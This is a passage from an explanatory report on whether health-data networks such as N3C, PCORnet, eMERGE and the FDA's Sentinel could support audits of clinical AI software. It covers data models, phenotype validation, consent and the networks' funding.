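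N3C's main phenotype was the machine-learning model, while PCORnet's investigators wrote explicit rules based on symptoms and diagnoses after an infection and checked them against clinicians' reading of charts. The division wasn't strict, since *A machine learning-based phenotype for long COVID in children* (Lorman, Razzaghi and colleagues, 2023) also used machine learning within RECOVER.

Each method suits its network. A coordinating centre can send the same rules to every site, where staff can read them before running them. A model with hundreds of features works only if every site constructs those features the same way, and its developers may need to see the data when something goes wrong. All of Us needed regular meetings to install the model in one database, and PCORnet has dozens of databases.

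But RECOVER can't show which design gives more accurate answers. The networks applied different definitions to different patients, and many of PCORnet's partners also sent individual records to a central enclave for RECOVER.

Both designs also shared weaknesses. Mandel notes that combining the data can hide real differences between hospitals, and that non-academic institutions and places with weak data systems, such as nursing homes, are often under-represented. An audit through either design could easily miss the places with the fewest staff to notice that an AI system is failing.

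RECOVER also tried getting records from patients directly. In Castro and colleagues' study, volunteers used an app to authorise their doctors' and hospitals' patient portals to send data to the researchers. An auditor who recruited patients this way would depend less on hospitals' cooperation and could follow each patient across several hospitals. However, only 11 per cent of eligible participants shared their records, and those who did were older, better educated and more often white than the rest. Patient portals are also unlikely to contain an AI system's output log.

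### Five months offline

N3C went offline on September 27, 2025. At a community meeting in January, N3C (2026) called the shutdown "sudden and unexpected" and attributed it to an order by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, to consolidate its technology platforms. The shutdown was unrelated to N3C's performance. The later guide for returning users gives a narrower explanation: HHS was consolidating its technology spending, and N3C had to pause while officials negotiated the payment terms of its contract. N3C's enclave runs on Foundry, a commercial platform from Palantir.

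Four days after N3C closed, a funding dispute shut down much of the federal government until November 12. NCATS staff received special permission to keep protecting the data. Researchers regained access for less than two weeks in December, when they could export their code, and N3C reopened to existing members on March 2, 2026, according to Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened*.

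The patient data survived, and N3C says that none left the enclave. N3C had published its data as numbered releases, each a snapshot of the database, but researchers who came back can now use only release 192, from May 2025, and release 197, the last one. In January N3C listed more than 190 others as "lost". According to its April guide, it has archived them and removed users' access, so NCATS could presumably restore one.

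Researchers also had to rebuild much of the work they had done inside the enclave. Staff had saved the code of 1,022 of the 1,034 projects, but many researchers had written theirs in a tool that no longer existed and had to adapt it to new software. Researchers also had to recreate any intermediate data sets and get their projects approved again. Records of their export requests from late 2024 onwards were no longer available.

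Suppose an auditor had used one of the closed releases to show that a bleeding-risk model missed twice as many bleeds in women as in men, and the developer disputed the finding. Neither side could now repeat the calculation on the same data. They could try it on release 192, but if the result changed, they would not know whether the cause was the newer data, the adapted code or a mistake in the original audit.

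To make an audit repeatable, someone therefore has to keep the exact data, the patient definitions, the program, the software it ran on and the results, as well as publish the method. The contract must also guarantee access even if the host changes supplier. N3C closed its old releases because it could not afford to keep them all open. An audit programme could save money by preserving only the data behind its published findings.

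A federated network wouldn't solve this problem automatically. PCORnet's sites refresh their data every quarter, so each site would have to save a fixed copy of its data for the auditor, and losing any one copy would make it impossible to repeat the audit exactly. But a dispute over one platform contract couldn't make every site's records unavailable at once.

The closure would also have interrupted continuous monitoring. If hospitals had installed a faulty update in October 2025, an auditor who relied on N3C could not have investigated it there until March 2026 at the earliest. HHS includes the FDA, so audits in N3C would leave the regulator and the evidence under the same department. Nothing suggests that HHS closed N3C because of its research, but an auditor would want a guarantee that the department could not shut down an inconvenient investigation.

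### The new N3C

N3C now stands for National Clinical Cohort Collaborative, and NCATS plans to extend it from COVID-19 to all diseases. It has also redesigned the system to depend less on one supplier. Previously, the platform where researchers worked also took in and processed the raw records. In July, N3C (2026) presented an arrangement with three operators. The Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation in Indiana, links records from different sources. Axle Informatics, a contractor, receives the raw records and harmonises them. Palantir runs the environment where researchers work, which receives only the processed records that an approved project needs.

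This should make it easier to replace one company without closing everything, and it limits what each operator can see. It doesn't remove the dependence on federal money and decisions. In April, N3C (2026) announced that it had full funding for the 2026 financial year, including a $4 million increase.

Institutions that contribute data will be able to choose how much control they keep:

- Committee review: NIH's data access committee decides on each project, and the institution doesn't have to do anything further.
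- Standing limits: the institution rules out certain categories of use in advance, and the committee applies those limits.
- Opt-out per project: the institution can review each request and keep its records out of that project. If it doesn't respond within 30 days, N3C treats this as approval.

The new N3C would probably bring more hospitals into an audit than PCORnet does, because a site would have to act to stay out of a query rather than to join one, and busy institutions often don't respond. The first option is best for an auditor, since a hospital that chose it could not withdraw from an audit it expected to go badly. The third would allow that withdrawal, and the second might let a hospital exclude all evaluations of AI, depending on which categories N3C offers.

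N3C says that every government agency, including HHS itself, must submit the same access request as other users under NIH's new controlled-access rules. Approval lasts one year and researchers can renew it twice, so an auditor monitoring a product for more than three years would need to apply again. As before, only reviewed aggregate results can leave the enclave.

The draft code of conduct that N3C presented in July lists "algorithm validation" among the activities it covers, which is encouraging for auditors. But the draft also restricts users to the research in their approved request and still forbids them to identify or contact the institutions behind the data. N3C invited comments on the draft for 14 days and plans to keep revising the code, so permission for algorithm validation isn't settled.

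N3C also has to persuade hospitals to rejoin, because each must sign a new data transfer agreement (DTA) before it can send more records. Under the old system, 98 agreements were in place by February 2024, according to *Impact of COVID-19 Diagnosis on Weight Trajectories of Children*. N3C's July presentation lists "5 signed DTAs" under its plans for the autumn and winter of 2026, so this seems to be a target rather than a count of agreements already signed. N3C stopped accepting COVID-19 data in October 2025 and was not taking in other records in April 2026. Until hospitals sign and start sending data again, an auditor could use N3C to study how AI systems performed in 2025 or earlier, but not to study versions that hospitals have installed since.

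## What did eMERGE show about moving algorithms between hospitals and about consent?

A total from fifty hospitals means little unless every hospital counts the same kind of patient. eMERGE has worked on that problem since 2007, when the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of NIH, created it to find out whether ordinary health records could support genetic research. The member hospitals had biobanks, which store patients' DNA samples. To compare people who had a disease with people who didn't, researchers first had to find both groups in records that doctors had written for other reasons.

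eMERGE began with five sites and about 17,000 existing samples. By its fourth phase it had 10 clinical sites and about 25,000 newly recruited patients. It repeatedly sent one definition to many hospitals, which ran it on their own records and checked the results by reading charts. Although eMERGE never audited an AI product, this is the closest precedent for sending one test of an AI system to many hospitals.

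### Fifty charts, then twenty-five

Each eMERGE phenotype starts at a lead site, where investigators write a description of the condition, lists of diagnosis codes and drugs, and a flow chart. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the phenotype is then tested. Reviewers at the lead site, usually clinicians, read the records of about 50 patients to check whether the phenotype classified them correctly. A second site runs the phenotype on its own records and checks about 25 charts. Where possible, two people read the charts and a more senior colleague settles disagreements. The two sites revise the phenotype until they are satisfied, and then the rest of the network runs it.

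The main measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients flagged by the phenotype who have the condition. Lead sites generally aim for more than 90 per cent. Kho, Pacheco and colleagues (2011) reported the first results in *Electronic Medical Records for Genetic Research*. Four of the five original sites achieved PPVs between 94 and 98 per cent, while the fifth, which was looking for dementia, achieved 73 per cent.

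Phenotypes also did well at hospitals that had not written them. In *PheKB*, Kirby, Speltz and colleagues (2016) analysed an online library that eMERGE uses to share its phenotypes, and found a median PPV of 96.0 per cent at the sites that wrote them and 97.5 per cent at the sites that adopted them. These figures cover only phenotypes with published results. Sites had usually had a chance to correct those phenotypes, so a first attempt at a new hospital would probably do worse. The samples are also small. Even if reviewers confirm all 25 patients in a flagged sample, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true PPV is above about 89 per cent.

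A phenotype with a high PPV can still miss many patients, which can be a serious problem for an auditor. Genetic researchers can tolerate missed cases if they find enough others. In Pacheco and colleagues' study, a phenotype for patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had a PPV of 90 per cent but found only 38 per cent of those patients. An improved version, which also searched doctors' notes, found 54 per cent.

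Suppose the bleeding-risk software scores 10,000 patients as low risk and 150 of them bleed. That rate, 1.5 per cent, exceeds the auditor's limit of 1 per cent. But if the phenotype for bleeding detects only 54 per cent of the bleeds, the hospitals will count 81, or 0.8 per cent, and the software will pass. Reviewers can find the missed bleeds only by reading the charts of patients whom the phenotype didn't flag, and most of those charts will contain nothing relevant.

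Pacheco and colleagues propose a way to reduce that work. Each site first selects patients with at least one diagnosis code related to the condition. Clinicians then classify a random 100 to 200 of them, aiming for at least 50 confirmed cases. The sites can test every later version of the phenotype on the same patients without reading more charts. An auditor could also use this method, although it would still miss bleeds for which nobody entered a code.

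*ePhenotyping for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm in the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics* reports that the chart reviewers for a phenotype that finds aortic aneurysms worked blind. Reviewers in an audit should likewise not know how the AI scored a patient, especially because many of them would work for the hospital being audited.

### The same instructions, different patients

Before eMERGE tried a common data model, each site had to turn an algorithm's written description into a program for its own database. This took two to three weeks, according to *Facilitating phenotype transfer using the OMOP common data model in eMERGE* (Hripcsak, 2019). In the paper's experiment, all ten sites converted their records to OMOP and received ready-made programs for type 2 diabetes and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Seven of the nine sites that tried the diabetes program ran it within a day.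 The slower sites took 14 to 144 days because they had other priorities or had to reload their data.

Converting the databases had taken 4 to 12 months, and Hripcsak estimates that it would take 10 to 20 phenotypes to make up for that work. PCORnet's sites have already converted their records to a common data model, so an auditor there could expect the faster speed for anything the model contains.

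The ready-made programs also gave the researchers a way to check the sites' earlier work. Five sites compared the diabetes patients whom the new program found with those whom their original version had found:

| Site | Found by both | Original only | New only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 0 | 4 | 95% |
| B | 1,179 | 95 | 30 | 95% |
| C | 242 | 381 | 250 | 43% |
| D | 735 | 1,165 | 18 | 55% |
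| E | 3,139 | 819 | 1,588 | 72% |

Agreement here is twice the number of patients that both versions found, divided by the sum of the two versions' totals. At site D, the original version found 1,900 people with diabetes and the new one found 753. An auditor who asked that hospital how many diabetic patients a model had missed could have got very different answers depending on which version it used.

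The disagreement had many causes. One site had originally programmed a different algorithm from the one in the instructions. Elsewhere, staff had used only inpatient diagnoses. Data had gone missing when a hospital merged two record systems, and some laboratory tests had only local names, which the new program didn't recognise. The new programs also contained mistakes, including a missing diagnosis. Hripcsak concluded that the data and databases caused more of the disagreement than the logic did. Some sites couldn't make the comparison, in some cases because they had lost their original results.

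*Facilitating phenotype transfer using a common data model* (2019), the published version of the study, recommends sharing the program itself so that nobody has to reinterpret a written description. That would remove one source of error, but an auditor would still have to check charts at every site, or at least at those with surprising results, because even a correct program will give a wrong answer if half the diagnoses never reached the database.

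Phenotypes that search doctors' notes are harder to move. At one site, many dermatology records were on paper, so a phenotype for eczema missed many patients. Software counted a patient as having an abnormal heart rhythm even though the note said it was "no longer present". Educational leaflets pasted into patients' notes also caused errors. Some hospitals couldn't run programs written in certain languages, and one spent a long time deciding whether it could share software it regarded as its intellectual property. Each of these phenotypes took at least six months to develop and check, though other sites could then install it in weeks.

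Machine-learning phenotypes may be harder to move between hospitals. The asthma phenotype, which included a machine-learning model, did worse at the second site, possibly because of how it used counts of certain features in a record. Denny and Ritchie note in *Phenotype Discussion Summary* that the evidence that such phenotypes could move between hospitals was less convincing than the evidence for rule-based ones. N3C's long COVID model had the same difficulty.

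Even a simple set of rules has to be updated. eMERGE's diabetes phenotype from 2011 had a PPV of 98 per cent when three sites checked it. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* reports that researchers who reused it years later had to add a newer set of disease codes and the diabetes drugs that had since come on the market. An auditor who monitors a product over several years would therefore need to repeat the chart reviews periodically.

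### What stayed and what moved

Clinical notes often contain names and other identifying details, and some sites restrict who may use them. eMERGE's sites could avoid sharing whole notes by running the text-search software themselves and sending only its output.

That output still described individual patients. To connect a gene with a disease, researchers must know which people have both. eMERGE's coordinating centre therefore collected and checked data from every site, then prepared them for dbGaP, NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, so that other scientists could use them. NIH had introduced a policy on sharing such data around the time the network started.

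eMERGE's fourth phase moved more of the health record into a central data set. *Analytic Choices Shape Genomic Risk Estimates from Electronic Health Records* describes this data set as containing all the participants' diagnosis and procedure codes, along with selected drugs and laboratory results.

An audit would not need the genetic data, and often would not need a shared repository. Each site could run the phenotype, have reviewers check a sample of charts, and send the auditor its total counts and how often the reviewers agreed with the phenotype's results. Without seeing any charts, the auditor could then correct the counts, at least roughly, for the errors the reviewers found.

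### What patients agreed to

In eMERGE's first phase, four of the five biobanks asked patients to opt in. The fifth, Vanderbilt's, included patients unless they opted out and was by far the largest, with 92,000 people.

Many biobanks use broad consent, in which a person agrees once to any future research that an oversight body considers appropriate. A proposed change to US research rules in the early 2010s would have required consent even for research on samples without names, though broad consent would have been enough. NIH therefore paid eMERGE to ask patients what they thought.

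Smith, Sanderson and colleagues (2016), in *Conducting a large, multi-site survey about patients’ views on broad consent*, explain how the network did this. It drew its sample from about 2.4 million recent patients of 11 clinical centres, and deliberately included more people from groups that research often misses. It then mailed 90,000 questionnaires. Each described one of three imaginary biobanks, which the researchers assigned at random:

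- The biobank let participants choose which kinds of research to allow, and controlled who could use the data.
- The biobank asked for broad consent and controlled who could use the data.
- The biobank asked for broad consent and made the data openly available.

Exactly 13,000 people replied, about 16 per cent of those eligible. Roughly two-thirds said they would take part, and the proportion did not differ between the three versions. Parents were more cautious about their children. *Parents’ attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobanks* reports that 55 per cent would enrol their youngest child, again with no difference between versions.

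Earlier research had suggested that most patients don't prefer broad consent to the alternatives. The two findings are compatible, because each person in the eMERGE survey saw only one version. Patients may prefer more control when they have a choice, yet still join a biobank that doesn't offer it. The survey also asked about a hypothetical biobank, and most people who received the survey didn't respond, so real enrolment could be quite different.

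Clayton, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the impact of translational genomic research*, add that willingness was lower among Black respondents and people with less education, lower incomes or less trust in health care. An audit that relied on volunteers would therefore tend to leave out some of the patients whose results most need comparing. The early biobanks already had this problem. At three of the five sites, more than 96 per cent of participants were white.

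Consent to research is also the wrong permission for many audits. Broad consent covers future research, but a regulator's inspection or a hospital's check on its own software may not count as research. Broad consent also covers only the people who gave it, while an audit of the bleeding-risk software needs the records of everyone the software scored. An audit that uses existing records and releases only totals usually depends on whether the law allows it without each patient's consent. The survey's own sites asked their IRBs to waive formal consent because the risk was minimal.

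The researchers sent those requests to each institution separately because they weren't sure every site would accept another IRB's decision. They wrote one protocol and submitted almost identical documents everywhere. The whole survey took more than two years of weekly or fortnightly calls, which is too long for an auditor investigating a suspected fault.

Permission can also expire. Children who joined eMERGE with a parent's permission had to consent again when they turned 18, and some sites couldn't find them or got no reply. In one case, a laboratory found a dangerous genetic variant in a participant who had turned 18 before the result was ready. The site couldn't tell the parents or the patient until the patient had agreed to stay in the biobank and be contacted. The patient agreed and learned the result before the study ended.

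### Telling 25,000 people their risk

eMERGE at first mostly used patients' data without telling them what it found. Later phases returned results about how patients would respond to drugs, then about single genes that cause disease. In the fourth phase, patients and their doctors received a report on the risk of common diseases such as breast cancer and diabetes. The report combined a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, with single-gene results, family history and medical information.

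NIH's *Outcomes of Electronic Medical Records and Genomics (eMERGE) Genomic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that roughly 25,000 people had received a report by late 2024. Early data from several sites showed a statistically significant uptake of risk-reducing measures for several conditions. The main planned analysis compares patients at high risk with everyone else. Both groups got a report, so the comparison can't by itself show what patients would have done without one.

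This part of eMERGE resembles the use of a medical AI system more than the earlier phases, because the network gave doctors their patients' calculated risks and then followed what happened. It also raises the question of who should tell a patient's doctor about an error, which an audit would have to settle before it starts. If a chart reviewer discovers that software wrongly scored a patient as low risk, and the patient is still taking drug X, somebody should tell the doctor. An auditor who sees only totals can't do that, so the hospital would have to. Several participants died during eMERGE's third phase, leaving sites unsure whether they could warn relatives, so the network now asks participants when they enrol to name someone who should receive their results if they die.

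### After the fourth phase

The fourth phase was due to end in April 2026. NHGRI plans to keep following the same patients until April 2030, to give each at least four years of follow-up instead of one. In January it invited Vanderbilt to apply for up to $1.2 million a year to continue as coordinating centre, starting in December 2026 at the earliest. It invited the existing clinical sites to apply separately. The funding depends on successful applications and on NIH's budget.

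The plan does not include recruiting more patients. For that, NHGRI has started a separate Population Genomic Screening Network, which will enrol more than 30,000 people at six sites over five years, according to GenomeWeb's *NHGRI-Funded Population Genomic Screening Network to Study ‘Full Cycle of Implementation’* (2026). An auditor could still reuse eMERGE's published phenotypes after updating them and rechecking them against charts. However, the auditor would need another network to run them on the patients whom hospitals' AI systems are scoring now.

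## Has a regulator ever run such a network?

The FDA has run a federated network for drug safety, the Sentinel System, since 2016, after a multi-year pilot. PCORnet and eMERGE mainly serve researchers, whereas Sentinel's results go to the FDA, which can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market. However, the agency now plans to replace the federated design with a central database.

### Why Congress ordered it

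In 2004 the painkiller Vioxx came off the market because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes the public outcry that followed and the demand for better ways to detect such harm. At the time the FDA depended heavily on reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies. According to *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases*, such reports miss many cases, vary in quality and don't show how many people took the drug.

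In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which required the FDA to build a system to look for risks in the health data of at least 100 million people. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008 and tested the method in a pilot called Mini-Sentinel. The full system opened in February 2016, according to the FDA.

The law also lets the FDA require a drug company to study a serious risk after approval only if the agency first finds that side-effect reports and Sentinel won't be sufficient. If Sentinel is sufficient, the FDA does the study itself. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) counts 26 serious risks, involving 11 drugs, that the FDA had decided to study in Sentinel under this rule by the end of 2024. The agency had finished assessing 16 of them.

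### Insurers' bills and ready-made programs

Most of Sentinel's data are claims, the bills that pharmacies, doctors and hospitals send to insurers. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* explains that claims completely capture a person's outpatient prescriptions, medical visits and hospital stays while the person belongs to the health plan.

The partners include national commercial insurers, the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and some organisations that provide both care and insurance. By April 2024 their databases held 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States, presumably because people get a new identifier when they change insurer. About 129 million people were enrolled at the time and generating new records.

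Each partner converts its data into Sentinel's common data model and, after every refresh, runs software that checks more than 900 features of the data. For most questions the FDA can use ready-made modules, such as one that calculates how often an outcome occurs and another that compares two drugs. An analyst fills in the drug, the outcome, the patients' ages and the length of follow-up, and the coordinating centre sends the resulting program to the partners.

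Sentinel's partners normally return only totals, but its analysts, like PCORnet's researchers, sometimes need data on individual patients. The partners remove direct identifiers such as names before sending these data, according to the FDA's (2025) privacy assessment. Eleven analyses between 2022 and 2024 retrieved individual patients' histories.

Another module searches for harms that nobody has specified in advance. It checks all kinds of diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people start taking a drug. The FDA had tried it on eight products by the end of 2024. Most of the results matched side effects already known from clinical trials. Two alerts led to formal inquiries, and the FDA closed both at a preliminary stage. An auditor could search in a similar way for harms from AI that nobody had thought to count, but should expect to spend time on false leads.

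### From a bleeding report to a decision

One of the pilot's best-known inquiries examined dabigatran, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) that the FDA approved in 2010. The agency soon received many reports of serious bleeding. All anticoagulants can cause bleeding, and doctors may be more likely to report it when the drug is new, so the reports couldn't show whether dabigatran caused more bleeding than warfarin, the older alternative. The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare bleeding rates among people who had just started one drug or the other. In November 2012 it announced that the rate did not appear to be higher with dabigatran, and it left its recommendations unchanged.

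A more recent study, *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026), compared dabigatran with two newer competitors, rivaroxaban and apixaban. It used claims from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme. An earlier study had found that rivaroxaban had a worse balance of benefits and harms in people aged 65 and over, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was also true of younger people.

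The program selected people aged 21 to 64 who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and had taken no anticoagulant in the previous six months. It followed each person from the day after the first prescription until they had a bleed or stroke, stopped the drug, switched to another or left the insurer. A bleed counted only if it was the main diagnosis for a hospital stay. In earlier checks, the original bleeding definition had a positive predictive value of 89 to 97 per cent.

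More than 173,000 people qualified. Those on apixaban were sicker on average than those on rivaroxaban; for instance, 8.3 per cent had chronic kidney failure, compared with 4.6 per cent. The researchers gave some patients more weight than others until the groups resembled each other in the characteristics recorded in claims. After this adjustment, there were 11.6 cases of major bleeding outside the skull per 1,000 person-years on rivaroxaban and 6.4 on apixaban. The two groups had similar rates of stroke. People on dabigatran had more strokes than either group.

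The weighting can't correct for differences that claims don't record, and half the patients were followed for no more than about two months. The ready-made tools could also compare only two drugs at a time, while the earlier study had compared several together. Bradley and colleagues therefore reran that study with the two-drug method and got much the same results. Auditors who reuse standard programs will sometimes need a similar check.

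Another inquiry led to a new warning for beta-blockers, a type of heart drug that doctors also use to treat a kind of birthmark. During routine monitoring, the FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with one of these drugs. Doctors were giving them to children for many unapproved purposes, and the agency had little idea how often, so it used Sentinel to find out how many children took them and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It considered the results along with side-effect reports, published cases and data from poison centres, then approved a warning for the whole class.

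The Sentinel Operations Center lists 86 studies that the FDA worked on in Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. The studies contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. For 17 of them, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. Sentinel was usually only one of several sources for these decisions.

The FDA has also used Sentinel to reconsider its own rules. Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, can dangerously reduce white blood cells, so patients had to have regular blood tests, and a programme required doctors to document the results. Sentinel measured how often doctors followed the testing rules and how often patients' white blood cells fell dangerously low. After seeing this and other evidence, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation requirement was unnecessary, and the agency ended the programme in June 2025. A regulator might also want to know whether doctors use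 an AI system as its instructions require.

### Questions that Sentinel can't answer

Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns, or 58 per cent. For concerns that arose while the FDA was reviewing a new product, the figure was 165 of 187 between 2016 and 2021, or 88 per cent. The FDA generally documents why Sentinel is insufficient only when it is about to require a company to do a study, so these concerns aren't a random sample of safety questions.

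The Sentinel Operations Center breaks down the reasons from 2022 to 2024. The figures below exclude cases in which the FDA wanted to look for unexpected harms in pregnancy, and one concern can appear in several rows.

| Why Sentinel was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Claims lacked structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Diagnosis and billing codes couldn't identify the condition well enough | 43 |
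| Nobody had validated a set of codes for the condition | 25 |
| The information was in doctors' notes | 25 |
| The data didn't follow patients for long enough | 25 |
| The study needed another data source that was unavailable | 21 |
| Too few people took the drug or had the condition | 3 |
| The analysis tools couldn't do the calculation | 1 |

When Sentinel fell short, the records usually didn't contain what the FDA needed. Too few patients or a lack of suitable software was almost never the obstacle. Missing data could easily limit an AI audit too, because a bigger network doesn't help if none of its members recorded the model's outputs.

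The FDA can also require more accuracy than researchers do. A validated claims definition for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, had a positive predictive value of 90 per cent, close to what eMERGE's sites aim for. The FDA still decided that it needed either a review of medical charts or a definition developed specifically for patients with multiple sclerosis, the people taking the drugs in question. If an audit could lead to the withdrawal of an AI product, its developer would probably demand similar precision.

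To get more clinical detail, the FDA has paid for a collection of health records linked to claims. The collection covers over 25 million people, far fewer than Sentinel's claims data. The FDA chose partners partly for their ability to share raw data. In December 2025 the agency told drug companies that this work had shown that many of the gaps could be solved, according to minutes in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025).

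### Public health work under contract

Bradley and colleagues' study did not need IRB oversight because the FDA carried it out as public health surveillance, which federal rules don't count as research when a public health authority conducts or authorises it. The researchers didn't need patients' consent either, because the insurers had already collected the claims and the researchers used them without identifying details. US privacy law has a separate exception for public health.

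This removes two of the obstacles that PCORnet's and eMERGE's researchers faced. But the exemption depends on who requests the work and why. A contractor working for the FDA could rely on it, while a university team that ran the same program for its own purposes would normally be doing research. The FDA could probably also claim the exemption for an AI medical device, since it is responsible for the device's safety, but its claim would be weaker for hospital software it doesn't regulate.

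The exemption doesn't require anyone to answer. Congress told the FDA to build the system with public, academic and private organisations, but did not order insurers to join. Partners take part under contracts and are paid for their work.

The FDA has more control over Sentinel than a researcher has over PCORnet. According to the Sentinel Initiative, the agency sets the priorities, issues the project requests and reviews all the work. It doesn't have to persuade a steering committee of hospitals that a question is worth studying.

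Sentinel's money comes partly from Congress and partly from fees that drug companies pay the FDA. In 2019 the FDA was preparing contracts worth up to $220 million for three Sentinel centres, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Sentinel To Begin Expansion This Fall*. In March 2026 Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, which has long led the coordinating work, received a temporary contract worth up to $31.7 million over 18 months (HigherGov, 2026).

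Companies renegotiate the fees with the FDA every five years, which gives them some influence. In the latest talks, they asked for quarterly meetings about Sentinel, more access to its data and more explanation of how the FDA decides whether Sentinel is sufficient. They also argued that their fees should add to public funding, not replace it. Fees from AI developers could support an audit network in the same way, but the developers could then bargain over the network at each renegotiation.

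### Why drugs are easier than devices

Congress wrote the 2007 mandate for drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, and insurers' records are well suited to tracking them. A pharmacy claim contains a code that identifies the drug, its manufacturer and its strength. A claim for a hip replacement usually doesn't show which model of artificial hip the patient received. Medical devices sold in the United States carry unique identifiers on their labels, but insurers rarely receive these identifiers.

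Software leaves even less trace, because the bill for a scan normally doesn't show whether an AI system read it, let alone which version or what it reported. In the bleeding-risk example, the insurer would know that the patient took drug X and later went to hospital with a bleed, but not that the hospital's software had scored the patient as low risk.

An audit could combine the hospital's output log with the insurer's records of later hospital stays, using tokens like PCORnet's to match patients. Both organisations would have to cooperate, and the audit would exclude patients whose insurer didn't take part.

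### Towards a central database

At a meeting in November 2025, the FDA told drug companies that Sentinel 3.0, the next version of the system, would hold all the data on one central platform. FDA staff would analyse the data directly and need less help from outside experts, according to the minutes. The FDA's *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6* describes a "data broker", a single contractor that would buy or license health data from many suppliers. Another contractor would run a government-owned platform. Harvard Pilgrim's temporary contract is meant to keep the existing system working until the agency awards a competitive one, according to the FDA's *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026).

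The FDA's stated aims are efficiency and flexibility, and it hasn't said that federated queries gave wrong answers. Still, the move is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a federated audit network, because the regulator with perhaps the most experience of one now prefers central data. Central data will make odd results easier to follow up, but will also expose Sentinel to the kind of contract dispute that closed N3C.

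The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, set up a federated network called DARWIN EU in 2022, with Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam as the coordinating centre. The partners convert their records to OMOP, as N3C did, but keep them locally, so the agency doesn't have to move patients' records across national borders. They include hospitals and databases of family doctors' records as well as insurers, so some hold clinical details that Sentinel's claims lack. DARWIN EU has concentrated on medicines too, so it doesn't solve the problem of identifying software.

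### What an AI network could borrow

The most useful thing to copy may be the rule that the FDA must consider Sentinel before it requires a company to do a study. A similar rule for AI would give the regulator a steady reason to use and improve the network, and would make developers do studies when the network's data weren't sufficient. The network would need a budget that doesn't depend on winning a grant for each question, and contracts that already cover the next query.

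Reusable programs would also work for AI audits. Once the sites stored outputs in a standard format, an auditor could run the same program on a different product by changing a few settings. The FDA publishes Sentinel's results and the code for its comparative analyses. If an AI auditor did the same, developers could check how the auditor reached a finding.

Sentinel's pace would be a problem for auditing AI, however. In 2019 a report suggested that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, might cause heart defects in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The FDA had run two analyses by 2020 and found no link. In 2022 it ran another on other birth defects, which also found no link, but the agency was still reviewing it in September 2025. The drug didn't change in those six years, but an AI developer could have replaced its product several times.

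The partners' incentives would differ too. An insurer doesn't make or prescribe rivaroxaban, so it has little reason to hide the bleeds. A hospital has much more to lose from an honest count of an AI system's mistakes, because it chose the system, trained its staff to use it and may be liable for those mistakes. An AI network would therefore need stronger checks on its sites than Sentinel needs on its insurers, such as comparing a hospital's figures with claims from an insurer that covers the same patients.

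## Which records would an audit need, and do the networks hold them?

Missing records would hamper an audit of AI even more than they hamper Sentinel. Hospitals' databases describe patients and their treatment in detail, but the common data models that make those databases searchable have almost nowhere to record the software output shown to a doctor.

### Six facts about each patient

Suppose the bleeding-risk software scores a 70-year-old woman as low risk, her doctor prescribes drug X, and she bleeds three weeks later. Before counting this as the software's mistake, an auditor needs to know:

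1. that the software ran for this patient before the doctor prescribed the drug
2. which version ran and with what settings, such as the score at which the hospital treats a patient as high risk
3. what data the software read
4. what score or warning it produced
5. whether the doctor saw the score, and what the doctor did next
6. what happened to the patient

The settings matter because two hospitals can install the same version, choose different cut-offs and get very different numbers of warnings.

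The common data models of PCORnet and OMOP cover the list unevenly:

| What the auditor needs | PCORnet 7.0 | OMOP 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the AI | Absent | Absent |
| Version and settings | Absent | No general place for them |
| Input | Partial: structured data, but no notes or images | Partial: structured data and notes |
| Output | No table of its own, though a catch-all table could hold it | Partial: terms that software extracts from notes; scores could go in general tables |
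| Doctor's response | Partial: prescriptions, orders and procedures, but not whether the doctor saw the output | Partial, with the same gap |
| Patient's outcome | Present for care that the site knows about | Present for care that the site knows about |

PCORnet currently offers version 7.0 of its common data model, from 2025, on its website. In its guide *OMOP CDM*, HL7 International, a health data standards body, asks new users to adopt OMOP 5.4 because development of version 6.0 stopped.

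OMOP has a table for devices, but OHDSI defines a device as a physical object, such as a pacemaker, a bandage or a crutch. The closest match to an AI output is a table of terms that language software extracts from doctors' notes, described in HL7 International's *Note NLP OMOP Table*. A hospital could also try to store a bleeding score as a measurement or an observation.

PCORnet has 25 core tables, and a score would most likely go in the one it describes as a "Table to store everything else". However, the coordinating centre doesn't expect to use that table in its queries. PCORnet also tells sites to avoid derived variables, meaning values calculated from other data. A score already in the hospital's record system arguably isn't a derived variable, but an auditor would want the network to confirm that.

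PCORnet could add what is missing without waiting for a new version of its whole data model, since the last one took more than four years. It allows supplemental tables for particular studies, which only the participating sites fill in, and it can later move a useful table into the core model. An audit could begin with a supplemental table for AI outputs, although the table would need quality checks like those PCORnet already runs on its other data.

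### The record changes after the software reads it

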